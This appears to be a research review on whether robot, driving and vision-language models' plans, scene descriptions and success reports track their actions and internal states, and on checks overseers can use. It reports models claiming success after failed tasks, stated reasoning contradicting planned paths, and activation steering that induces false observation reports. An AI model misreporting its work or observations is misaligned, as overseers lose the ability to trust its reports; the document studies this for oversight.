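In November 2026, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk tested whether the same internal states produce both the words and the movements of the robot model Galaxea G0.5. G0.5 is well suited to this test because a single network with a single vocabulary produces its written plan, the token that selects an arm and the tokens that encode the motion.

To find the states behind the words, they used the Jacobian lens, a method developed by Gurnee and colleagues. Like the logit lens, it takes a vector from the middle of the model and estimates which words the model is about to produce, but it also allows for what the remaining layers would do to that vector. Researchers calculate how a small change in the vector would alter the model's final vectors, at the same position and at all later ones, and average the result over passages of ordinary text. This gives a matrix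 J for each layer, and every word w then has a direction at that layer:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector the model uses at the end to score the word w. The further an activation points along v, the more it pushes the model toward writing w, now or later.

Palnitkar and Kurdydyk used these directions to edit G0.5's activations. If an activation has a coordinate of 5 along "right" and 1 along "left", the edit swaps the two values and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They applied it in most layers of the second half of the model, and in a few earlier ones, while G0.5 processed the instruction and wrote its plan.

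### The plan changes and the arm does not

The test used one moment from each of 120 recorded tasks. In 75 of them, the instruction named one hand and the model selected one arm. The researchers counted an arm as reaching if any of its joints moved more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) in the motion the tokens encode. One arm reached in 35 cases, and it was always the arm the instruction named.

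They also tried two stronger interventions. In the first, which they call forcing, they wrote the plan's side words and the arm tokens for the model. In the second, they replaced part of the model's memory of the prompt with memory from a prompt that named the other hand. That memory has two parts because only six of G0.5's 24 layers use attention to look back at earlier positions. The other 18 are recurrent, meaning each keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with every token.

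| Intervention | Plan names the other hand | Only the other arm reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction names the other hand | 30 of 51 | 10 of 35 |
| Lens edit | 45 of 51 | 0 of 35 |
| Forced plan words | Forced | 2 of 35 |
| Forced plan words and arm tokens | Forced | 3 of 35 |
| The same forcing, with attention memory of the other hand | Forced | 6 of 35 |
| The same forcing, with recurrent memory of the other hand | Forced | 21 of 35 |

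The lens edit changed 88% of the plans that named a side, more than a real change of instruction did, but it never redirected a reach. In eight cases, the plan named one hand and the robot still reached with the other. The edit did stop 11 of the 35 reaches, while ten random edits stopped five at most.

The zero is less striking beside the first row, where naming the other hand in the instruction itself redirected only 10 reaches. G0.5 is hard to redirect by any route that uses language. The 60% for recurrent memory also needs qualifying. The other arm reached in 10 cases when the memory came from a prompt that said "free hand" and in 12 when it said "bare hand", though neither phrase names a side. So perhaps half of the effect comes from erasing the original hand, and the rest from supplying the other one.

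### Separate routes for words and movement

To find where in the model the words and the movement diverge, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk ran the model with both versions of the instruction. They copied the output of particular layers from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference between the runs this reproduced. Attention layer 15 alone reproduced 44% of the change in the plan's side word and 56% of the change in the arm token, but none of the change in the motion tokens. The 18 recurrent layers together reproduced all of the change in the motion tokens, while the six attention layers reproduced 37%.

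Recurrent layers outnumber attention layers three to one, which could account for some of this. But in a separate analysis of 221 public recordings, six randomly chosen recurrent layers still carried 33% of the change in the motion tokens and only 9% of the change in the arm token. Those recordings also contain mismatches that occurred without anyone altering the model's internals. The plan named a side in 164 runs, and the arm token contradicted it in 15. In all 15, the researchers had changed the hand in the instruction.

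The network's design doesn't make this split inevitable. Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which G0.5 probably started from, has the same arrangement of layers but no robot training. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk gave it a text puzzle in which it wrote a plan for moving a marker left or right, then a sign and eight digits in place of the arm and motion tokens. When they forced the plan to name the wrong direction, the digits matched the plan in 192 of 200 prompts. G0.5's arm followed a forced plan in 2 of 35 cases. Training on robot data may have weakened the link between plan and action, or reaching may be a different kind of task from moving a marker. Testing G0.5 on the same puzzle could help separate these explanations, but its network got none of the first 50 pairs of prompts right.

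These results all come from one model. The researchers decoded the movements from its tokens and never ran them on a robot. They tested whether editing what the lens reads changes the movement, not whether the lens can predict the movement. It might predict well in undisturbed runs, since the words and the movement both follow the instruction. The prediction could fail if something changed the instruction's effect on one but not the other.

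This result also differs from the zebra case because "left" and "right" came from the instruction, not from the cameras. The researchers found the same two routes when they changed the object named in the instruction, though the effect on the motion tokens was tiny. They did not add an object to what the robot sensed.

### Internal edits that do move robots

Other researchers have changed robots' behaviour by altering a model's activations. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) worked with π0.5, a model that controls a physical arm. They recorded its activations over 50 ordinary runs of a task and trained a linear formula to estimate from them what the robot would do, such as whether it would grasp a mug by the handle. During later runs, they made the smallest change to the activations that moved the estimate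 into the range they wanted.

| Desired behaviour (50 runs each) | No intervention | Better wording of the prompt | Internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps a mug of coffee by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Picks a banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Picks a glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 100% |

These figures are consistent with the G0.5 result because Buurmeijer and colleagues took their directions from what the robot did, while the lens takes its directions from what a model is about to write. G0.5 also responds to edits of the first kind. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk took the whole change that a new instruction makes at one layer and split it into the part that the lens can read and the part that it can't. Pushing the model along the unreadable part changed which arms moved in 35 of 36 cases, while pushing along the readable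 part did so in one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with G0.5, because its edits did start from words. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector raises the scores of certain words. The researchers picked neurons linked to "fast" or "slow" and held them at a high value. In a simulator, the robot model OpenVLA moved its gripper 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons raised than with the "slow" ones raised.

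The results on a physical arm were more modest. Raising the activity of neurons linked to "low" produced the lowest lifts of a toy penguin over ten runs, but doing the same for "high" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited movements, and the researchers calculated what the edited model would have done. Still, word-linked neurons clearly affected the movement. Both of these models use attention throughout and have no recurrent layers, so words and movements may share a pathway, whereas G0.5 has separate pathways for them. Speed may also be easier to change than which arm the robot uses. Nobody has run the same edit on both designs.

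Robots that navigate by written instructions also respond to edits. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) used an edit to push one navigation model to write out its reasoning before acting, which it did less often with an unfamiliar fisheye camera. On a real robot, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. But an operator switched the edit on only after the robot had failed, so each rescued trial was a second attempt, and the researchers report no comparison with second attempts made without the edit.

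Together these studies show that a disturbance inside a robot model can change what the robot does. They include no observation reports, because no one asked the robot what was in front of it.

### Rewriting what the robot wrote

A gentler intervention replaces the text of the plan instead of editing the activations. The results conflict even for a single model, DeepThinkVLA, which writes its reasoning before it moves. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave the model a corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with what it had written for the correct instruction. They report that correct text repaired the robot's behaviour and that wrong text corrupted it, mainly in tasks where only language determines the goal.

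*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a less consistent link between a robot's reasoning and its movement. Deleting the reasoning changed the gripper command in 18.6% of the movement segments, and replacing it with gibberish changed the command in 22.2%, so the movement does depend on the text. But when the researchers altered a single claim, such as which object to take or whether the robot was already holding something, the movement didn't reliably change in the way the new claim implied.

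The two findings are compatible if the text matters most when the camera images aren't enough to determine what to do. A robot told to fetch one of two visible cups needs the words to choose between them, while a robot whose text wrongly denies that it is holding a cup still has the camera images. That would make false observation reports less worrying, since the robot could still move correctly, but it would also mean that correcting a report may not correct the robot's behavior. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Do What You Say* that even when a plan is correct, a robot's actions can fail to produce the outcome it describes, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

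### Driving models and the scenes they describe

The most direct counts of false observation reports come from self-driving models, because some of them describe the road before they choose a path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. If a model cites a fallen tree as its reason for changing lanes, that reasoning is faithful only if the car would have gone straight on without the tree.

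They trained several versions of a driving model and tested each on about 20,000 scenes from German roads. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each step fitted the next. In a check on 100 examples, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time. The first version in the table learned only to match the path of an expert driver. The second also earned a reward whenever a separate critic model found its steps consistent.

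| What the judge compared | Trained on the path alone | Also rewarded for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description and camera image | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Stated decision and planned path | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| All five comparisons at once | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The version that learned from the path alone therefore gave a scene description that contradicted the image nearly half the time, yet it matched the expert's path slightly better than the other version did. Good driving evidently doesn't require an accurate description. This would make sense if the path depends on visual information that the description leaves out.

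Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist or a fire, to 66 scenes. The consistency-trained model's reasoning responded appropriately in 18.2% of the scenes and its path did so in 31.8%, but the two responses were consistent with each other in only 7.6%. The figure for Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model, was 4.6%. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three. In one scene with an added cyclist, the version trained on the path alone wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

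Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency has limits as evidence. A model could write flawless reasoning from scene to decision while computing its path some other way. G0.5 shows that a model can have such a separate computation, which only an intervention can reveal.

An earlier Alpamayo model did no better in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026), which covered 300 runs over 100 scenes. The study compared the objects named in the model's explanations with the labelled positions of objects around the car. In the 282 runs with usable labels, the explanations included 25 invented objects and left out a pedestrian in 94 cases. When the model wrote that it would stop, its planned path kept the car moving 37.9% of the time.

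The pedestrian count probably overstates the danger. It includes anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, many of whom a careful driver wouldn't mention. The model may also have detected people it left out of its text, since its text and the car's path are only loosely connected.

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera's images and blocked out a tenth of their area. In 14.3% of the runs, the path changed but the explanation stayed the same, so nobody could have told from the explanation that the path had changed. In another 83.4%, both changed, which they class as faithful. That label is generous, because some of the new wording may have had nothing to do with the altered images. Changing only the random seed gave different explanations in 88 of the 100 scenes.

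### Claims of success after a failure

A robot's report on its own work is also an observation report, since a statement like "the mug is on the shelf" describes the world. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) put four language models in charge of a simulated household robot. The models received text rather than images. One tool listed nearby objects, and others moved the robot, grabbed or placed an object, and indicated whether the action had worked. At the end, the model reported whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared its report with the simulator's record.

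The harder task was to swap a mug and a cube, which requires putting one of them down somewhere else first.

| Model | Attempts at the swap | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |

Every model that failed claimed success after some of its failures. DeepSeek claimed success after all of its failures, about 75 on this task. Claude never failed, so the study can't show whether it would have admitted a failure. The models date from 2025, and the researchers ran heavily compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which may have made them perform worse.

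Some of the false reports came before the model had done anything. It would decline to start the swap, saying it had already finished. This looks like the human error of intending to lock the front door and later remembering having locked it. A simpler explanation is that the model reported success because reports on tasks usually end that way. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

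False reports can also remain after the task ends. The system saved each one in a searchable memory, labelled with the outcome the model had claimed, and offered it as guidance for later attempts. Qwen did slightly worse at the swap as these memories accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that the mislabelled ones were the cause.

### Tasks that contradict the scene

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, studied the step before a robot moves, in which a language model turns an instruction into formal goals. They took tasks from two household simulators and created 2,574 mismatches between the instruction and the list of objects in the scene. In the most extreme kind, the scene had none of the objects the task required. For example, the instruction might be to put soap in the washing machine when the scene contained only a table and a plate.

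They tested 12 models and measured what share of the objects in each model's goals did not exist in the scene. In the simulator with the more complex tasks, GPT-4o's share rose from 1.0% on the original tasks to 36.8% on the contradictory ones, and Gemma-2-9b's rose from 4.4% to 52.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, at 6.0%, and was the only model that sometimes explicitly reported that it couldn't do the task. Telling a model which of its objects didn't exist helped only partly, lowering Gemma's share to 38.2%.

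These models may not have misreported the scene. A goal such as "soap inside washing machine" may just be the instruction translated into the required notation, not a claim that a washing machine is present. Requiring formal goals may also have discouraged the models from objecting, much as strict answer formats did when OpenAI removed the charts from its questions. A low rate, on the other hand, can understate the problem. One model, asked to turn on a missing washing machine, set the goal of turning on the shower. That goal mentions only real objects, but carrying it out could do more harm than looking for an appliance that isn't there.

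The errors in both household studies and the false scene descriptions in the driving studies are ordinary failures of grounding, meaning that the model did not tie its words to the information it had. No experimenter altered the model's activations in any of these studies. A stray internal concept might have caused some of the errors, as it might cause an ordinary false caption, but none of the researchers looked for one. The altered camera images and misleading patches discussed earlier are a separate case, because their false content reaches the model through its sensors.

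### Injecting a percept into a robot

No published experiment seems to have injected a percept into a robot model and then asked it what it sensed. The closest work, by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, studied vision-language models that have no body. The claim that robots would report an injected object as something in front of them is therefore an inference from those models.

A visual concept added at the image tokens would probably reach the words of a robot's plan much as it reached Gemma's captions, because many robot models start as VLMs and process camera images in the same way. Häon and colleagues also found that training a VLM to control a robot shifted less than a quarter of its feed-forward neurons to predicting actions, and many of the others still represented recognisable concepts.

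It is much less certain that an injected "cup" would affect the arm. Facing an empty table, G0.5 might write that it is reaching for a cup but stay still, or it might reach for a cup while its plan mentions only the table. Researchers could find out by injecting "cup" and recording both the plan and the arm's movement, but they would have trouble asking G0.5 where the cup came from. A model that can no longer solve a simple text puzzle may not be able to answer a question about its own activations, so its plan might be the only report researchers can get.

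## What an overseer can conclude from a reported observation

If a robot's written plan is the only account of what it sensed, its overseer has to decide how far to rely on that plan. Suppose an inspection robot writes that a pipe has a crack. The overseer could stop the line, ask the robot again or send someone to look. The best choice depends on how often such reports are wrong and whether a second check could be wrong for the same reason.

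### Self-reports or outside checks

Some researchers hope that models will help overseers by reporting on their own states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that models could tell people about their beliefs, goals and uncertainties, which would spare researchers from reverse-engineering them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) adds that models might describe internal objectives that outsiders have no other way to see. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) suggest in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that a model could monitor itself and flag an abnormal state before it causes harm. Such a monitor would need no extra hardware and would be present for every observation.

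Others would accept only evidence that the model cannot influence. A fluent report may have no connection to the state it describes, and Hahami and colleagues warn that safety plans built on such reports could give false assurance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that self-reports can change greatly with the prompt and answer format, and that capable models might misreport their states strategically. It also describes training that has made some self-reports more faithful, so part of the problem may come from current training methods.

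A middle position is to use outside tests to find out which self-reports deserve trust. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) require a trustworthy report to match what the model does and to arise from the process it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose products for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, but never trained it to describe those preferences. Early in training, its choices fitted the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions hardly matched its own choices (0.25). The correlation between its descriptions and its choices later rose to 0.83.

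The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate self-reporter, and measured how much the newly trained parts that mattered for choosing overlapped with those that mattered for describing. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. An overseer could therefore use it to learn something about a report's reliability without reading the report. But the accurate models all started from the later stage of training and the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the overlap may partly reflect the amount of training. Measuring it also requires access to the model's internals, and nobody has tried it on reports about pictures.

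Both sides could accept a self-report as evidence if they knew its error rates. But error rates measured in a test may not hold in ordinary use. In the injection experiments, removing one sentence from the prompt made Gemma list far more of the injected concepts as visible.

### What a second answer adds

An invented example shows how much the error rates matter. Suppose 2% of the pipes a robot inspects have a fault. The robot reports 90% of the faults, but it also reports a fault in 5% of sound pipes. When the overseer asks again, the robot repeats 95% of its true reports and 90% of its false ones. The overseer also has a separate sensor, which has the same error rates as the robot's first reports but makes its mistakes independently. The table shows the results for 20,000 inspections.

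| Evidence | Pipes with a fault | Sound pipes | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 400 | 19,600 | 2% |
| The robot reports a fault | 360 | 980 | 27% |
| The robot reports a fault and repeats it | 342 | 882 | 28% |
| The robot and the sensor both report a fault | 324 | 49 | 87% |

Most reports are false even though the robot is usually right, because sound pipes are so much more common. The rest follows from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

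odds after = odds before × P(evidence | fault) / P(evidence | no fault)

The odds of a fault start at 1 to 49. The first report multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the sensor's report does the same. The repeated answer multiplies them by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, because the robot would probably have repeated itself whether or not there was a fault.

An internal disturbance could produce this pattern. If a stray concept of a crack is active whenever the robot processes the picture, it will still be active when the overseer asks again. The first answer is also part of the conversation by then, and the robot may be staying consistent with it. The overseer would learn more from a withdrawal, which would reduce the chance of a fault from 27% to about 16%, but in this example the robot withdraws fewer than one report in ten. If the sensor finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%.

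Repeated answers are weak evidence in practice. Miah and colleagues tried to detect when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was answering about an unrelated image by sampling 11 answers and measuring how much their meanings varied. This scored 0.606 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking whether answers stayed the same across four rewordings of the question scored 0.550. Their explanation is that no analysis of the answers can recover evidence that the input never contained.

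### Matching the check to the cause

A false observation can come from a missing or unrelated image, from misleading pixels, or from something inside the model. The table shows which of these causes each check could expose. Researchers have tested only some combinations of cause and check, and the other entries follow from how the checks work.

| Check | Missing or unrelated image | Misleading pixels | Concept active inside the model |
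|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the image removed or replaced | Often | No | Yes, if the disturbance persists |
| Free description plus a yes-or-no question | Unknown | Unknown | Sometimes |
| Log that the model does not write | Yes | Only with a different sensor | Yes |
| Detector that runs before release | Mostly | Untested | Unlikely |
| Training to decline | Mostly | Untested | Untested |

Asadi and colleagues propose the idea behind the first check. If a model's answers to a type of question hardly change when the image is removed, the model is not basing them on the image. The check could also work for the zebra with the injected pizza. If the overseer swaps the photograph for a grey square and the model still reports a pizza, the report did not come from the photograph. This works only while the disturbance lasts. If it may have passed, showing the model the original photograph again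 is more useful, since the model should no longer report a pizza. Neither rerun would expose an altered image, because the false content depends on the picture.

A rerun can also give ambiguous results. Matching answers may only mean that the X-ray showed what the model would have guessed anyway. If the answers differ, the model may have used the X-ray the first time, or it may have invented two different findings. Ben-Levi and colleagues set aside cases with differing answers as impossible to classify. The check also requires at least one extra run per answer, which may be too slow for a moving robot.

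### Asking for a description as well

In the captioning experiments of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, asking whether an object was present failed to detect most of the injected objects that free captions exposed. An overseer who checks for a pizza in the obvious way, by asking whether there is one, may therefore miss it.

A conflict between the model's caption and its answer to a direct question could be a warning. Gemma nearly always answered yes to the direct question when the object was in the photograph. So if the model mentions a pizza in its caption but answers no when asked whether there is one, the pizza is probably not in the picture. Here a second answer from the same disturbed model helps, because the disturbance affects the two kinds of answer differently. The researchers did not test this combination as a detector. It would probably work best if the overseer asked the two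 questions in separate conversations, so that the model could not copy its first answer.

Free descriptions are easy to produce but take effort to use, because someone has to compare them with the direct answers. They also leave things out. The captions in this study were at most 40 tokens long, so a caption that doesn't mention a pizza is only weak evidence that there is no pizza in the photograph.

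### Records that the model does not write

Ahmed and colleagues point out that the person who reads a radiology report or an invoice entry has often not seen what the model received. Even a basic log that recorded whether an image arrived and kept a copy would help. Asadi and colleagues note that after a failed upload, a model may describe an image without any sign that something is missing. An overseer who found no image in the log would know that the description wasn't based on one, without having to judge the model's honesty or internal state.

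An overseer can record more from a robot, such as raw camera frames, joint positions and the force on the gripper. In the household simulation described earlier, only the simulator's own record showed that the models' claims of success were false. The robot's memory could not replace that record because it contained the same false claims. Joint positions are especially useful when a robot's movements can differ from what it says, because they show which arm moved, regardless of the plan.

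A log may not be independent in the way the pipes example requires. A misleading patch in the camera's view also appears in the stored frames. A person might spot a printed patch but would probably miss pixel changes too small to see. A depth sensor or a scale would be less likely to fail at the same time as the camera. Keeping and checking these records takes storage, extra equipment and people's time, and it reduces the privacy of anyone recorded.

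### Detecting ungrounded answers before release

A separate program can check whether an image suits the question before anyone sees the answer. Miah and colleagues tested such a detector in June 2026 with 14 vision-language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They paired each question separately with the right image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field, and a black image. Without the detector, the models answered between 76% and 100% of the inputs they should have refused. The rates given earlier, 57.3% to 75.0%, are shares of all inputs, and they could not exceed 75% because a quarter of the inputs had the right image.

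The detector uses CLIP, an older network trained to match images with text. At each of CLIP's layers, it measures how closely the best-matching patches of the image fit the question. With the right image, the match tends to grow stronger in later layers. This measurement alone reduced unsupported answers to 7.5% of all inputs. A fuller version also checks for blank images, identifies the general type of image and uses the model's own judgement. It reduced the rate to 5.9–7.2% and added about 6% to the running time.

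The stronger models' own judgements were useful. When each model also had to classify the image as related or unrelated as part of its answer, Claude's rate of unsupported answers fell from 57.3% to 11.5% and GPT-5.4's from 72.6% to 17.7%. An older model, BLIP2, stayed at 75%. This supports the view that self-reports have some value, although the models were judging their input and not an internal state.

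The detector is weakest where a mistake might matter most. In one collection of chest X-rays, CLIP's match score was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from someone else's. The detector also checks only whether the image is relevant to the question. A photograph of a zebra is relevant to "What is in this picture?", so the detector would probably pass an answer about pizzas.

### Training models to decline

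Developers can train the model itself to refuse instead of adding a detector. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported a method with two stages. The first trains the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to match each question only with its own image. The second shows the model each question with the right image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image, and trains it to decline unless the image is the right one.

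The researchers applied the method to ten models, some more than once, which gave 15 trained versions. Before training, the models answered as though the image were valid for 45.0% to 88.2% of invalid images. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%. Human checks suggest that the automatic judge overcounted these answers, so the true rates are probably lower. Ordinary refusal training was not enough. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on unanswerable questions about valid images instead of on invalid images, it still answered 77.3% of the time when the image was invalid.

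As with the detector, wrong images from the same field were the hardest. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong images from the same field.

The main drawback is that the trained models also refuse valid images. The four versions of Qwen wrongly refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of them, compared with 2.6% before training, and one version of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3%. The next table compares training with other methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a smaller set of questions that the researchers kept for development.

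| Method | Answers to invalid images | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Model first judges whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Separate image-matching detector | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Training to decline | 6.0% | 29.2% |

The detector looks slightly better than training here, but the trained model correctly answered 45.4% of questions with valid images, compared with 38.4% with the detector and 55.2% for the unmodified model. A detector can only discard answers, while training can also improve them.

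Developers can adjust the balance between wrongful refusals and answers to invalid images after training. The researchers made the trained Qwen less inclined to begin a refusal, which reduced wrongful refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with answers to invalid images at 10.3%. A hospital might accept many refusals if a radiologist reviews them, but a robot that stops at every fourth valid picture would be little use. Poor visibility would make this worse, since the trained model's refusals rose to 63.0% when the researchers blurred valid images.

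### Training models to notice injections

None of these methods teaches a model to recognise that a concept came from inside. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tried to teach this to seven text models. They injected 500 concepts during training and tested the models on 121 others. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. It had no false alarms on unaltered inputs.

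The skill was narrower than these figures suggest. The trained Gemma 2 9B detected vectors built in other ways if they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, but it detected only 1% of those built with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. It had learned to recognise a certain kind of vector, so it might miss a disturbance that arose naturally.

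Training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, though the Qwen models lost less. Noticing an injection did not help models resist it. When the researchers steered Gemma towards particular wrong answers, the trained version gave those answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with 23% of harmful requests when nobody was steering it, up from 1% before training.

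A lighter method may avoid some of this. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers trained a single vector and added it at one layer of Gemma-3-27B. This raised the model's detection rate for new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it could already detect.

Models can also learn to identify where an injection took place. Hahami and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to pick out which of ten sentences contained an injection, and its average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. They report that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so on average the model still couldn't judge relative strength.

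### Accurate reports for the wrong reason

A report that a model was trained to give can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Someone who estimates the temperature outside from the date will usually be close, but will miss an unusual cold spell. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this problem causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They tested for it with quantities much simpler than concepts, such as the activation of a single neuron.

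Researchers trained models to report a neuron's activation while reading ordinary text, and the reports closely matched the true values. When the researchers replaced the activation with a different value, the reports for neurons in later layers mostly did not follow the change. The models had apparently learned to predict the activation from the text instead of reading the activation itself.

Training on replaced values as well as natural ones largely fixed this. It also helped with natural values in unfamiliar kinds of text, where the old clues were less reliable. But the models could not report on neurons or layers they had not been trained on. Tang and colleagues also note that reading a value is not the same as representing it as one's own state, so their method does not meet Lindsey's fourth condition for introspection.

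A high score on natural examples isn't enough for an overseer to conclude that a model can read its internal states. Someone also has to change the internal state and check that the report changes with it. Doing well only on altered states isn't enough either, because the model may be detecting anomalies without being able to read its normal states.

### Does better detection correct the source?

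These training studies all used only text, so they don't show whether a trained model would stop describing an injected pizza as part of a photograph. The closest evidence is discouraging. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues pushed Gemma towards reporting injections under the prompt adapted from Lindsey, it answered "yes" more often but still listed the concept as visible in about half of the trials.

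The detectors may also miss the visual injections that cause false sightings. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained theirs on vectors derived from text, and the detection rate depended on how closely a new vector matched the training vectors. In Gemma-3-27B, a concept's text and visual vectors differ considerably in the layers where visual vectors cause false sightings. Training a model to identify the right source would probably require visual injections, with real pictures of the same objects as controls. Without those controls, the model might learn to report an injection whenever it sees one of those objects in a real picture.

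### When developers steer a model in use

Developers who steer a model's activations to change its behaviour could cause a false observation themselves. For example, a company might add a vector to make a warehouse robot more careful about fire. If the vector also carries the concept of smoke, the robot might report smoke in a clear aisle. The overseer would see an ordinary observation report, with nothing linking it to the company's change.

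The risk probably grows with the strength of the steering, as it did when researchers injected concepts into Gemma. It may be lower for a vector that represents politeness or honesty than for one that represents something visible. Developers could test for the problem by asking the model to describe blank and familiar images with steering on and off. They could also record when steering is active, so an overseer who receives a strange report can consider steering as a possible cause.

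Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues show in experiments that steering can make a model report an object that isn't there, but they describe no case of this in a deployed system.
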